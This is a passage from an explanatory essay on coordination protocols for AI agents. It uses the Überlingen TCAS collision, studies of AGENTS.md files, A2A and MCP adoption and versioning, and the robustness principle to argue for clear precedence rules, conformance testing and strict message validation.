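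The researchers conclude that the agents communicated well but reasoned badly about what they received. The 86 runs with complete data directly support this. But an agent that stops after hearing from 28 others is missing most of the information, which means many of the failures began before the agents had the information they needed to combine. A shared message format wouldn't prevent either problem. The agents would need rules for deciding when they have enough information, who calculates the answer, and how the others adopt it. They could leave the arithmetic to ordinary software.

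Chu and colleagues found that a set procedure of this kind can help a lot. They asked five agents with private calendars to find a 20-minute slot when everyone was free. Some groups talked freely. Others also kept structured notes on who was available and which slots the group had rejected. A third set kept the notes and followed a procedure of narrowing down the time, proposing specific slots and then voting.

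| Model | Free conversation | With notes | With notes and a procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 1% | 2% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 17% | 36.5% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.5% | 38% | 63% |
| Qwen-Plus | 13.5% | 40% | 63.5% |

The procedure added between 23.5 and 40 percentage points to what the notes achieved. Agents in free conversation could have agreed to propose slots and vote on them, but they rarely found a time that suited everyone. Stronger models might organize themselves better. The researchers also wrote this procedure for a task they already knew, and the experiment doesn't show whether agents could write one as good. If agents could, Agora would let them save it as a document for others to reuse, but Marro and colleagues tested Agora only on requests that a single exchange could settle.

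## Protocols between agents and people

Developers can put a procedure in every agent's prompt, but they can't do that with people. A person may never have learned the protocol, may also be taking instructions from someone else, or may rely on unwritten background knowledge. Each of these can cause miscoordination even when the machines work perfectly. Aircraft collision avoidance, in which two computers agree on a plan that pilots then have to carry out, is an unusually well-documented example.

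### How two aircraft choose opposite directions

BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German report on a collision near Überlingen, describes the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II), a computer on board an airliner that works independently of air traffic control. The computer queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio, and they reply with their altitude. It then predicts the flight paths and recalculates every second how long remains until the aircraft are closest.

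There are two levels of alert. Above 20,000 feet, a traffic advisory comes about 48 seconds before the closest approach. Pilots hear "traffic, traffic" and should look for the other aircraft, but shouldn't maneuver yet. A resolution advisory follows at about 35 seconds and gives an instruction such as "climb, climb" or "descend, descend".

Choosing directions is a coordination game. One aircraft must climb and the other descend, but it doesn't matter which. When one aircraft's computer chooses a direction, it sends the choice by radio to the other, which takes the opposite direction. If both choose the same direction at once, the aircraft with the higher identification number switches. Like "the lower number goes first", this is a tie-breaking rule, and both computers have it before the aircraft meet.

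The pilots then have to move the aircraft. The design assumes that they react within 5 seconds and accelerate up or down at a quarter of g, the acceleration due to gravity. Starting from level flight, they reach the standard rate of 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, after another 3.1 seconds. In 35 seconds, the aircraft therefore moves

½ × 25 × 3.1 + 25 × (35 − 5 − 3.1) ≈ 710 feet

Two aircraft that start at the same altitude would end up this far apart:

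| What the crews do | Vertical gap |
|---|---|
| Both follow their advisories | about 1,420 feet |
| One follows, the other stays level | about 710 feet |
| One follows, the other makes the opposite maneuver at the same rate | 0 feet |

Ignoring an advisory halves the gap, but doing the opposite removes it.

### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane flying north over southern Germany collided with a Tupolev 154M flying west with 60 passengers. Both had been flying at 36,000 feet under the control of Zurich. One controller was covering all of Zurich's airspace from two workstations while his colleague rested, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had removed the visual conflict warning from his radar screen and cut off the main telephone system. A controller in Karlsruhe noticed the danger about two minutes before the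 collision but couldn't get through by phone. The Zurich controller was busy with a delayed Airbus and noticed the danger much later.

| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews heard "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | The controller told the Tupolev crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS issued "climb" in the Tupolev, which was starting to descend, and "descend" in the Boeing |
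| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the advisory, and the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down |
| 29 | The controller repeated his instruction |
| 22 | TCAS issued "increase descent" in the Boeing |
| 13 | The Boeing crew reported their TCAS descent to Zurich, but the controller didn't hear |
| 8 | TCAS issued "increase climb" in the Tupolev |
| 0 | The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board died |

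Each aircraft had descended about 1,100 feet. If the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it, so even the controller's late instruction would probably have prevented the collision. The TCAS plan would have worked too. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

Nobody had enough information to see this. TCAS didn't send its advisories to the ground, so the controller didn't know about them. He saw the Tupolev begin to descend, considered the problem solved and went back to the Airbus. According to the BFU, the Tupolev crew made their decision without taking into account that the Boeing had very likely received the opposite advisory. Only the copilot, who had no official role on that flight, questioned the descent.

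If pilots disobeyed, TCAS could reverse both advisories when the aircraft had ended up on the wrong sides of each other. However, the aircraft had to be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction, and these two descended with less than 100 feet of altitude between them. The designers had set such conditions to prevent frequent reversals, which would have made pilots trust the system less. Flight Safety Foundation describes a later version, 7.1, that adds reversal logic for cases where one aircraft maneuvers against its advisory and the two stay at nearly the same altitude.

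### Which instruction takes precedence

The Tupolev crew had two conflicting instructions and needed a rule for choosing between them. Written guidance existed, but the people who wrote it hadn't agreed on which instruction a crew should follow.

| Document in force in 2002 | Guidance |
|---|---|
| Technical standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Avoid maneuvers opposite to an advisory |
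| ICAO's flight procedures | Pilots keep their "best judgement and full authority" in resolving a conflict |
| TCAS manufacturer's guide | Follow the advisory, but the system is a backup to air traffic control |
| Tupolev flight manual | Controllers' instructions are among the most important means of avoiding collisions, but maneuvers opposite to an advisory are prohibited |
| Boeing operator's manual | Begin the advised maneuver immediately and never do the opposite |

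A group of European aviation authorities had advised pilots in a 1998 leaflet to follow TCAS if it conflicted with a controller. But the leaflet had no legal force for these flights, because neither airline's country belonged to the group.

Russia also had a right-of-way rule. A pilot who saw another aircraft on the left at the same altitude had to descend, and one who saw an aircraft on the right had to climb. The Boeing was on the Tupolev's left, so the rule required the Tupolev to descend, as the controller had instructed. BFU doesn't claim that the crew was following the rule. Still, it illustrates how a rule can work among people who share it and fail when some follow a different one. If both crews had used the Russian rule, the Tupolev would have descended and the Boeing would have climbed.

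Both crews had passed courses on TCAS, but only the Boeing pilots had practiced in a simulator. TCAS wasn't mandatory inside Russia, and neither of the two pilots flying the Tupolev had ever had to follow a real advisory. The BFU still believes they would have followed this one if the controller hadn't already told them to descend. If that is right, the conflict between the controller's instruction and the advisory mattered more than any gap in their knowledge of TCAS.

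The danger was already known. In January 2001, two wide-bodied jets nearly collided over Japan after a controller's instruction conflicted with a TCAS advisory and a crew maneuvered against the advisory. People on board were injured. *ACAS Bulletin 1* (Law, 2002), a safety bulletin from the European air traffic organization EUROCONTROL, described another conflict between TCAS and a controller, who was busy with a different problem. The Überlingen collision happened while the bulletin was being prepared.

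ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) describes how the organization then clarified the rule. The Japanese investigators published their report 11 days after the Überlingen collision, and in August 2002 ICAO asked countries to urgently make sure pilots knew not to maneuver against an advisory, even if a controller told them to. The following year, it amended its flight procedures to require pilots to follow the advisory "even if there is a conflict" with a controller's instruction. Pilots may depart from the advisory only if following it would endanger the aircraft, and warnings about stalling, wind shear or the ground take priority.

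Controllers need a matching rule. Under the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, a controller who hears that a pilot has received an advisory must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict". The rule works only if the controller hears about the advisory. Over Überlingen, the Boeing crew reported their advisory 23 seconds after receiving it, partly because the radio channel was busy, and a call from the Airbus drowned out part of the report. BFU therefore recommended that ICAO develop a way to send advisories to controllers automatically.

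### Pilots who know the rule and don't follow it

A clear order of precedence hasn't made pilots follow every advisory. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) analyzed 12 months of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours, and examined 1,176 resolution advisories that lasted at least 8 seconds. Drozdowski and Michalski's article on the study, *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA*, reports that pilots followed only 38% of them. In 58% of cases, pilots didn't follow the advisory or flew in the opposite direction. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, by the international federations of pilots and controllers (IFALPA and IFATCA), puts the share that flew in the opposite direction at 34%.

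Those figures probably exaggerate disobedience. A pilot who reacts in 5 seconds and accelerates as the designers expect needs 8.1 seconds to reach the required rate from level flight, and longer if the aircraft is already moving the wrong way. A strict check after 8 seconds can therefore count a pilot who is still changing direction as disobedient. Compliance was much better after 12 seconds, but pilots still flew almost a third of the advisories incorrectly. Michalski and Drozdowski also used a second method that credited pilots for a change of direction in progress, and with both methods they found that pilots didn't follow a substantial number of advisories correctly.

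Unlike at Überlingen, only one of the two aircraft received an advisory in 84% of these encounters, so no second crew was carrying out the other half of a plan. Even so, aircraft that followed their advisories passed at a greater vertical distance, and those that didn't follow them lost some of that margin.

Radar can't show why a pilot disobeyed an advisory, but EUROCONTROL and the airline association IATA surveyed 3,800 pilots from 95 countries, who reported not following 15% of advisories. The most common reason, given in 45% of those cases, was that they could see the other aircraft. A pilot who can see the traffic may feel better informed than a computer that has only its altitude, distance and direction. ICAO warns in its procedure that the aircraft in view may not be the one that caused the advisory, and that distances and movements are easy to misjudge at night. The pilot may also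 be right that there is no danger, which makes the rule harder to enforce. If pilots often break it without consequences, they will learn that they can.

### Signals for people who haven't learned the code

Some pilots disobeyed because they misunderstood the message. An earlier version of TCAS used the phrase "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" to tell pilots to climb or descend more slowly. *TCAS II version 7.1*, a page on the updated system, reports many cases in which pilots increased their vertical speed instead. The written procedure gave the phrase one meaning, but in ordinary English "adjust" doesn't specify a direction. The FAA, the American aviation authority, says version 7.1 replaced the phrase with "Level off, level off". A pilot can understand this instruction without remembering the manual.

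When a human driver stops at a crossing, pedestrians often look for a nod or a wave, but a self-driving car may have nobody to give one. Carmakers have therefore shown prototypes with outside displays, including written messages, strips of light and crosswalks projected onto the road. Pedestrians have no manual for these signals, and a green light could mean either that they may cross or that the car is about to go. If half the cars used it each way and otherwise looked alike, pedestrians couldn't tell from the light whether to cross. Someone who had learned the code from one maker's cars would be in more danger than someone who ignored the lights.

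A common standard could give a green display a single meaning, but pedestrians would still have to learn it from experience, which visitors and young children might not have. The standard would also have to specify whom the signal is for. If a car displays "walk" for an adult on the near side of the road, a child on the far side may read it too, even though cars in the other lane haven't stopped. The message "stopping" is safer because it describes only what this car is doing and matches a cue people already use, the car slowing down. A display is therefore probably more useful as a supplement to the car's movement than as a replacement for it.

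### Asking the user

Software agents can deal with some of these problems by asking the user. When an MCP server sends a form, the user can submit it, decline it or close it without choosing. MCP also recommends that a person be able to refuse a tool call, but doesn't require it.

A form can check that an answer has the right type, but not that the user understood the question. Suppose the purchasing agent asks its user for a delivery date for the pump seals. The user enters May 4, the day the pumps go back into service, assuming that the seals will arrive early enough for someone to fit them. The date is valid and the agent has used the protocol correctly, but the seals arrive too late. Asking "When do you need the seals in your workshop?" would help, but the developer would have to anticipate that users might confuse the two dates.

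Approval has a similar limit, because people can approve only what they notice. A user who agrees to an order for 20 seals may not see that the agent has also accepted partial deliveries. Users may also stop reading requests for approval if they come too often. It makes sense for agents to ask only before actions that are costly or hard to undo, and to put their own assumptions where the user will see them.

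People also give wrong answers, unlike the program that replied to the agents in Fleming and colleagues' trial. Over Überlingen, the Zurich controller told the Tupolev crew that the other aircraft was ahead and to the right, at two o'clock, when it was to the left, at ten o'clock. The instructor asked where it was and apparently searched the wrong part of the sky, although the copilot told him it was on the left. If a user's answer conflicts with an agent's own data, the agent should mention the discrepancy instead of treating the answer as final.

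### Instructions written for coding agents

People can also write down what an agent should know before it starts. AGENTS.md is a file in a software project that contains such instructions, and the Agentic AI Foundation's *Projects* page describes it as "a simple, open format for guiding coding agents". The format gives agents a predictable place to look but leaves the contents to the author. A typical file might describe how the project is organized, how to run its tests and which code style to use.

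*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, 2026) found that these files generally didn't raise agents' success rate, and that they increased the cost of running the agents by more than 20% on average. The paper tested the files on established programming tasks from popular projects, using instruction files written by language models, and on a new collection of tasks from projects whose developers had written their own files. The result held in both tests and for different models and coding agents.

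Gloaguen found that the agents followed the instructions in the files well, but that general overviews of the project didn't help, even though model providers recommend them. One likely reason is that an agent can learn how a project is organized by looking through it, so an overview adds text to process but little information.

A smaller trial, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), which tested two agents on three Python projects, also found no improvement in correctness. It could rule out only gains larger than about 10 to 15 percentage points, so it could have missed a gain that matters in practice. For example, if a file raises the cost of each attempt by 20%, the success rate must also rise by a fifth, such as from 50% to 60%, to keep the cost per completed task the same. In one version of the experiment, agents given the context selectively wasted fewer runs of the full test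 suite, so a file can save work even if it doesn't change the outcome.

The written rules that helped new agents in Du and colleagues' experiment came from problems that earlier agents had repeatedly run into, whereas many AGENTS.md files contain general descriptions and style advice. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction, suggesting that a short, project-specific command may lower the total cost by preventing failed exploration. It recommends testing each file on representative tasks before keeping it. Gloaguen likewise considers the files useful for specifying unusual coding practices.

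The most valuable instruction may therefore be one that its author wouldn't think to include. Developers who have always stored prices in cents may not mention it, because everyone they work with already knows. A new colleague would probably ask or learn it from the others, while an agent might write code that runs but treats the prices as dollars. People also can't easily guess which details an agent will miss, because people and agents notice different things, as Aharon and colleagues found when they compared focal points. Developers can find these gaps more reliably by recording the mistakes agents actually make, and adding a rule for each one that recurs, than by trying to describe the whole project in advance.

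## Adoption, versions and the unwritten habits around a standard

A standard for software agents, like the 1998 leaflet on TCAS, does little for those who haven't adopted it. It helps two agents only if both developers have implemented it, their versions are compatible, and each agent has reason to believe this about the other. If 80% of an agent's potential partners implement the standard, 80% of those have a compatible version, and the agent can recognize 80% of the compatible ones, the standard helps with only about 51% of partners.

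### How many firms use A2A

According to a picture caption in Rijo (2026), *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, an explainer from the advertising news site PPC Land, 5 of 22 AI firms use A2A. The caption doesn't name the firms, give the source of the count or define "use", which could mean offering an A2A agent to customers, running one internally or only announcing support. The count is therefore weak evidence about adoption in general.

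Taken at face value, the count implies that two different firms drawn at random from the list would both use A2A with probability

5/22 × 4/21 = 20/462 ≈ 4.3%

Firms differ in size, however, and if those five ran 80% of all the agents, two agents drawn at random would both support A2A about 64% of the time. Real pairings also aren't random, because companies choose their partners. A buyer's agent can look for a supplier's Agent Card before ordering, so low adoption may mean fewer suppliers to choose from rather than more failed orders. A company that runs the agents on both sides can adopt the standard for both at once. Vodafone, for example, is using A2A to develop a system of several agents, according to TM Forum's *How telcos are building safe environments for AI agents*.

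In June 2025, Google handed A2A to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, and reported more than 100 supporting companies. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* gives the total after the first year. But an organization can support a standard without running it. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have also built A2A into their cloud platforms, which makes it available to many customers who may never turn it on.

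Download counts suggest that MCP is much more widespread than A2A. The website veda.ng counted 328 million downloads of MCP's Python package and 14 million of A2A's. It warns that these aren't counts of users. Automated builds download the same package repeatedly, and developers who install an AI company's software may get MCP without having chosen it. PPC Land's *IAB Tech Lab's agent registry hits 10 with Amazon* (2026) reports that a new registry of advertising agents had ten entries in March 2026, all of them MCP servers and none using A2A. This also suggests that MCP is more widespread, though ten entries are too few to show much.

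### Committees and bandwagons

Firms can agree on a common standard by negotiating, or one firm can commit to a standard and wait for others to follow. The economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner compared these two methods in *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (1988). In their model, all firms prefer a common standard to none, but each wants its own to be chosen.

A simplified two-round version shows the difference. Each firm gets 2 if both adopt its standard, 1 if both adopt the other's, and 0 if they never agree. In the committee, each firm insists or concedes in each round, and they agree if exactly one concedes. In the market, each firm either adopts its own standard for good or waits. If only one adopts, the other follows, but if both adopt at once, they are stuck with different standards.

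The second round is the problem of the two diners who prefer different restaurants, so the firms agree four times out of nine and average 2/3 each. In the first round, each firm must be indifferent between its two options. Let p be the probability that a committee member insists, and q the probability that a firm in the market adopts:

Committee: 2(1 − p) + (2/3)p = p + (2/3)(1 − p), so p = 4/5

Market: 2(1 − q) = q + (2/3)(1 − q), so q = 4/7

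| | Agree in the first round | Agree by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Committee | 32% | 62% |
| Market | 49% | 57% |

The committee is slower because firms lose little by insisting when there is another round to come. But in the market, both firms adopt at once in about a third of first rounds, and the resulting clash is permanent. Farrell and Saloner found the same pattern in their fuller model, where the committee did better than the market even after they accounted for losses from delay. A mixture, in which firms negotiate but can also act alone, did better still.

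MCP and A2A each began at one company and later moved to shared governance. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and Google released A2A. Anthropic's rival OpenAI adopted MCP, and *MCP vs A2A in 2026* dates its support to March 2025 in its tools for building agents and to September in ChatGPT. Rocket Companies, an American mortgage lender, saw the potential of such standards but was taking longer to build an MCP server, according to VentureBeat's *The interoperability breakthrough*.

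In online advertising, two standards started at nearly the same time. They are AAMP, from the industry's technical standards body, IAB Tech Lab, and AdCP. IAB Tech Lab's chief operating officer says they overlap on 13 functions (Rijo, 2026). MediaPost's July column *What Happened To Agentic Media Buying?* (2026) blamed a "backroom debate on standards" for slowing adoption. In September, Jochen Schlosser, chief technology officer of the advertising company Adform, said that neither standard was running at scale.

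Schlosser also estimated that custom connections to the platforms that sell advertising space take 250 to 350 days of work, compared with 50 on a shared standard (reported in Rijo, 2026, *Neither of ad tech's two AI agent protocols runs at scale*). If each of the two standards took 50 days, a company could support both in 100, still much less than custom connections take. Farrell and Saloner's model leaves out this option, because in it a firm can choose only once. Being able to support both makes a split less damaging for software than for railway gauges, for example, though two agents that each support both standards then need a rule for which one to use.

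### Foundations, governments and registries

In August 2026, A2A joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation, which operates under the Linux Foundation. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) lists the AGENTS.md format and an open-source agent called goose among the foundation's other projects, and argues that neutral governance protects A2A from control by a single company. This matters to a firm deciding whether to adopt A2A, because a competitor that owned the standard could change it to suit its own products. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) adds that having the projects in one foundation could make it easier to combine agents and tools from different providers.

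The foundation can offer a visible place to settle disputes about the text of a specification, such as the two conflicting rules for when an A2A call returns. But its members don't have to implement A2A, and two specifications can still be inconsistent when they share a foundation. The foundation resembles Farrell and Saloner's committee, except that it began work on standards that firms had already released.

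Governments have so far mostly encouraged this work. Digital Watch's *U.S. AI Standards Shaping the Future of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* describes a panel on standard protocols for agents at the India AI Impact Summit. The panel included the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. Governments are also large buyers of software, so they could go further and require a particular standard in their contracts. Suppliers would then have a reason to adopt it before their competitors did.

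Internet engineers are working on how agents find each other. *AREG* (2026) proposes a registry of agents and specifies the format of each entry, how to number versions, how to withdraw an entry, and how to check a digital signature that shows whether anyone has altered an agent's definition since publication. It is an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit and which expires after six months unless somebody renews it, so it has much less standing than an agreed standard.

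A registry helps with the last of the three conditions, knowing what a partner supports. If both companies can see both entries, and each knows that the other checks the registry, they come close to the common knowledge that the two generals couldn't reach by messenger. But a signature proves only that the definition hasn't been altered, so an agent whose signed entry lists A2A may still implement it badly or use an old version.

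### From "working" to "TASK_STATE_WORKING"

A2A's version 1.0, released in March 2026, changed the text agents send to report a task's state. A task in progress was "working" in version 0.3 and is "TASK_STATE_WORKING" in 1.0, and the other states changed in the same way. Ghumare explains that the project had moved its definitions to Protocol Buffers, a system for describing data that has its own rules for writing such values.

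The meaning stayed the same, but programs compare text exactly. Suppose the purchasing agent's developer wrote this code for version 0.3:

```python
if state == "completed":
    collect_confirmation()
elif state == "failed":
    order_again()
else:
    check_again_later()
```

When the supplier's agent reports "TASK_STATE_WORKING", neither comparison succeeds, so the code checks again later, which happens to be the right response. But when the order is finished and the state becomes "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED", the code doesn't recognize that either, so it keeps checking forever and never reads the confirmation.

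Other developers might have handled an unknown state differently:

| What the old code does with a state it doesn't know | Result with "TASK_STATE_WORKING" | Result with "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED" |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps waiting | Correct, by luck | Waits forever |
| Assumes that the task failed | Orders another 20 seals | Orders another 20 seals |
| Stops and reports an error | The developer learns of the problem | The developer learns of the problem |

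The first response is the hardest to catch in testing, because the exchange looks normal until the task ends.

A client written entirely for 0.3 would usually fail earlier, because version 1.0 also renamed the operations. "message/send" became "SendMessage", and a server that supported only the new names would reject the old one. The table applies more to partly updated programs. A developer might rename the operations, see the first messages go through, and miss a comparison in another file. A dashboard that reads saved task records might never contact the server and so never get an error.

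Rijo explains that when two agents communicate directly over A2A, the client states its protocol version in a header (a labeled line sent with the request), and a server that doesn't support that version returns a specific error. The error exposes a mismatch that might otherwise have led to a misreading, but the two agents still can't work together.

If a share s of agents have moved to the new version and agents pair up at random, a pair has different versions with probability 2s(1 − s). This probability peaks at one half, when half the agents have switched. Each developer then has a reason to wait for the others. In a 1985 paper, Farrell and Saloner showed that firms unsure of each other's preferences can all stay with an old standard even when they would all rather switch together.

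The developers of A2A's software kits reduced this problem by including a compatibility mode. An agent that uses it can handle both version 0.3 and version 1.0, so a company can upgrade and still work with partners that haven't. But the six kits, each for a different programming language, weren't all ready at the same time. The JavaScript kit didn't reach its finished 1.0 release until July 22, four months after the specification was settled. Ghumare advises developers to plan around such delays. They will probably have to do so again soon, because A2A 1.1 was already close to release in November.

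As long as new agents also accept old messages, the remaining developers have little reason to upgrade, and everyone else has to maintain and test two versions. A published end date for version 0.3 would help only if developers believed that others would keep to it.

### Faults in real MCP servers

Even within one version, implementations contain mistakes. In *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026) studied problems reported in public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They started with 13,555 projects that used MCP's Python kit and narrowed them to 279 by removing unpopular projects, tutorials and the like. Those 279 projects had 9,742 closed issues (reports or requests that developers had dealt with). The researchers kept the 3,282 that were in English and about bugs.

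Only 407 of these, or about one in eight, concerned MCP itself, so most bugs in MCP servers seem to be the kinds found in other software. The researchers read the 407 issues and sorted them into five broad classes. People who work with MCP confirmed in a survey that all five occur in practice.

They recommend testing the boundaries between components, checking that responses have the promised form, checking the connection and its settings, and keeping logs separate. Separate logs matter because a server on the same machine as the application can send its MCP messages through standard output, where programs normally print text. Developers have a habit of printing progress notes, which is harmless in most programs but breaks the protocol in a server that uses standard output this way. A line such as "starting search" lands among the messages, and the application may fail to read them.

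The counts are approximate. The researchers used a language model to separate bugs from other issues, and the best models they considered correctly classified 77% of a 40-issue test set. They also left out faults in the models and in MCP's own kits. More importantly, people report only the faults they notice. If a server returns Fahrenheit to an agent expecting Celsius, nothing stops working, so the fault may never appear in the sample.

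### What adopters add for themselves

A company that adopts a standard may still have to add rules of its own. Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* describes an assistant built by Eon, a cloud data company, which used A2A to connect three specialist agents to the rest of the system. A2A didn't carry the identity of the person asking a question, or enough about where an answer came from for a second person to check it. Eon controlled both sides, so it could settle these matters internally, and it says it would choose A2A again. Another company whose agents had to work with Eon's would need to learn Eon's additions or have compatible ones.

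Standards can also create new choices. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* discusses what happens when a developer adds an MCP server for GitHub to Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which one agent assigns work to others. The system could already reach GitHub through a web browser and handle code changes through typed commands. Now it has to choose among three routes at every step, and they may interfere with one another. MCP standardizes how to call a tool but doesn't specify which of several similar tools to call.

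Agents and developers fill gaps in a standard with habits, and the habits can turn into requirements. For example, MCP recommends that servers list their tools in a stable order but doesn't say which order. Suppose a server has always listed its tools alphabetically, and an agent that tends to pick the first suitable tool keeps choosing "search". If the developer then adds "archive_search", which comes before "search" in the list, the agent may start searching the archive instead, although the server still follows the standard and the old tool still works.

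With enough users, somebody will depend on every observable behavior of a system, regardless of what is in its documentation. Software engineers call this Hyrum's law, after Hyrum Wright, who observed it while working at Google. Users can come to rely on the order of a list, the wording of an error message or the usual response time, even though nobody agreed to keep these the same. The developer often discovers that users rely on one of them only after changing it.

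### The trouble with being forgiving

Early internet engineers dealt with differences between implementations by calling for software that tolerated them. In 1980, Jon Postel, who edited many of the internet's first specifications, advised developers to be conservative in what they send and liberal in what they accept, which became known as the robustness principle. It made sense when specifications were vague and the priority was to get different machines communicating, because a program that stopped at every small irregularity would have been nearly useless.

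Many developers took the principle as a reason to accept malformed messages. Martin Thomson and David Schinazi criticize that practice in *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (RFC 9413, 2023), written for the Internet Architecture Board. They argue that a receiver that silently accepts a mistake gives the sender no reason to fix it. As more senders make the same mistake, other receivers have to accept it too. Eventually a new program that follows the published specification can't communicate with some existing programs, because their behavior has become the real standard.

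Web browsers displayed pages with missing or misplaced tags as well as they could, and page authors judged a page by whether it looked right in their browser. Anyone who built a new browser had to reproduce the existing browsers' guesses. That leniency has since become a long list of rules in the HTML standard for how to read a broken page.

JSON, the data format underneath MCP and much of A2A, has a smaller problem of the same kind. This order gives the quantity twice:

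```json
{ "part_number": "K7", "quantity": 20, "quantity": 2 }
```

JSON's specification recommends unique names within an object but doesn't require them, and it doesn't define how programs should handle a repeated name. Many programs keep the last value and some keep the first. If an order lists its quantity twice, first as 2 and then as 20, a company's security check may approve an order for 2 while its ordering system places one for 20.

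Language models tolerate far more variation than any of these programs. A model would interpret "TASK_STATE_WORKING" correctly without an update, and probably also "in progress", "still going" or a misspelling. This is useful in a single exchange, but it removes the failures that alert developers to a problem.

Suppose a supplier's agent marks its finished orders "done" in a structured message where an industry extension requires "completed". The buyers' agents are models that read the message directly, and 95% of them accept "done" without comment. The chance that the first ten buyers all accept it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the buyers used ordinary software and only half accepted "done", the chance would be about 0.1%. A supplier whose buyers use models is therefore much less likely to hear about the mistake, and other suppliers may copy it because the message works.

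A year later, a developer writes a cheaper buyer's agent in ordinary code. It follows the published extension, so it rejects "done". The developer could complain to dozens of suppliers, but will almost certainly add one line that accepts the word instead. In practice, new buyers' agents then have to accept "done", even though it isn't in the standard. Something similar has already happened on a small scale, when the maze researchers' grading software couldn't read the coordinates that GPT-5 agents used with each other.

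Switching models can also change how an agent interprets a message, even when the protocol and the code around it stay the same. A supplier's agent might read 04/05/2027 as April 5 for months, and American buyers would come to rely on that reading, as Hyrum's law predicts, even though the protocol didn't specify it. If the supplier then switches to a model that reads the day first, the agent will interpret the same date as May 4.

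How often this will happen is uncertain. Software kits process the outer fields of MCP and A2A messages before the messages reach a model, so those fields should stay fairly close to the standard. The risk is greater in free text, tool descriptions and loosely defined data, where the model does most of the interpreting.

### Testing and refusing

A conformance test checks whether an implementation does what the published standard requires. It can catch errors that developers' usual tests miss. If one team writes both a client and a server and misreads a rule, the two programs will share the mistake and still work perfectly together. Testing them only against each other is a form of self-play, which hides the mistake for the same reason that it hides private conventions among trained agents.

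When a protocol has many implementations, testing each one against the specification takes fewer sets of tests than testing every pair, and the saving grows as implementations are added. A2A has six software development kits, each of which can act as client or server. If every kit supports all three of A2A's technical interfaces, there are 108 combinations of client, server and interface to test. Testing the kits against the specification takes 36 sets of tests, one for each kit, role and interface. The A2A project already has an integration testing kit, and the Linux Foundation lists an interoperability specification and expanded testing among its plans.

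Writing tests can also help repair a specification. Anyone who tests when an A2A call returns has to choose between the two conflicting rules, which exposes the conflict. But a test can enforce only what the standard requires. A supplier's agent would still pass if it shipped duplicate orders or marked an order "completed" as soon as it was booked.

The other remedy is for agents to reject messages that break the rules. Thomson and Schinazi favor this in many cases because failures draw attention to errors that silent correction would hide. For the purchasing agent, software could check each message against the schema before passing it to the model, and return an error that identifies the faulty field. The model would then interpret only what the standard doesn't specify.

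A supplier that starts rejecting malformed orders may lose them to competitors whose agents work out what the buyer meant. Each supplier might prefer a market where everyone was strict, yet still do better by being lenient itself. Strictness is therefore easiest to introduce early, before many faulty programs are in use, which is an argument for A2A's developers to begin now. A large platform could also impose it on everyone at once.

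An agent could enforce a standard without rejecting every deviation. It could accept a harmless deviation but send a warning and set a date after which it will refuse. It could be strict about actions that are hard to undo, such as placing an order, and lenient about requests for information. It should also distinguish mistakes from additions. If every old program rejected any field it didn't recognize, nobody could extend the protocol, so the standard has to specify which unknown fields to ignore.

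Developers can discourage some unwanted habits by making software that relies on them fail early. Programmers using the language Go came to rely on the order in which one kind of collection listed its contents, although that order was never guaranteed. Go's designers made the order vary at random so that any program that depended on it would soon fail in testing. Google's Chrome browser similarly includes meaningless values in places reserved for future options when it opens encrypted web connections. A server that wrongly rejects unknown options then fails immediately instead of years later, when a real option appears. An A2A testing kit could likewise send invented optional fields, or the same task list in different orders.

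Test results would be more useful if partners could see them. A registry could record which tests an agent had passed and for which version, so a buyer's agent could check before placing an order. The record would be reliable for fields and task states. For the parts of a message that a model interprets, the industry would first have to agree on the right answers, and the supplier would have to rerun the tests whenever it changed the model to keep the record current.
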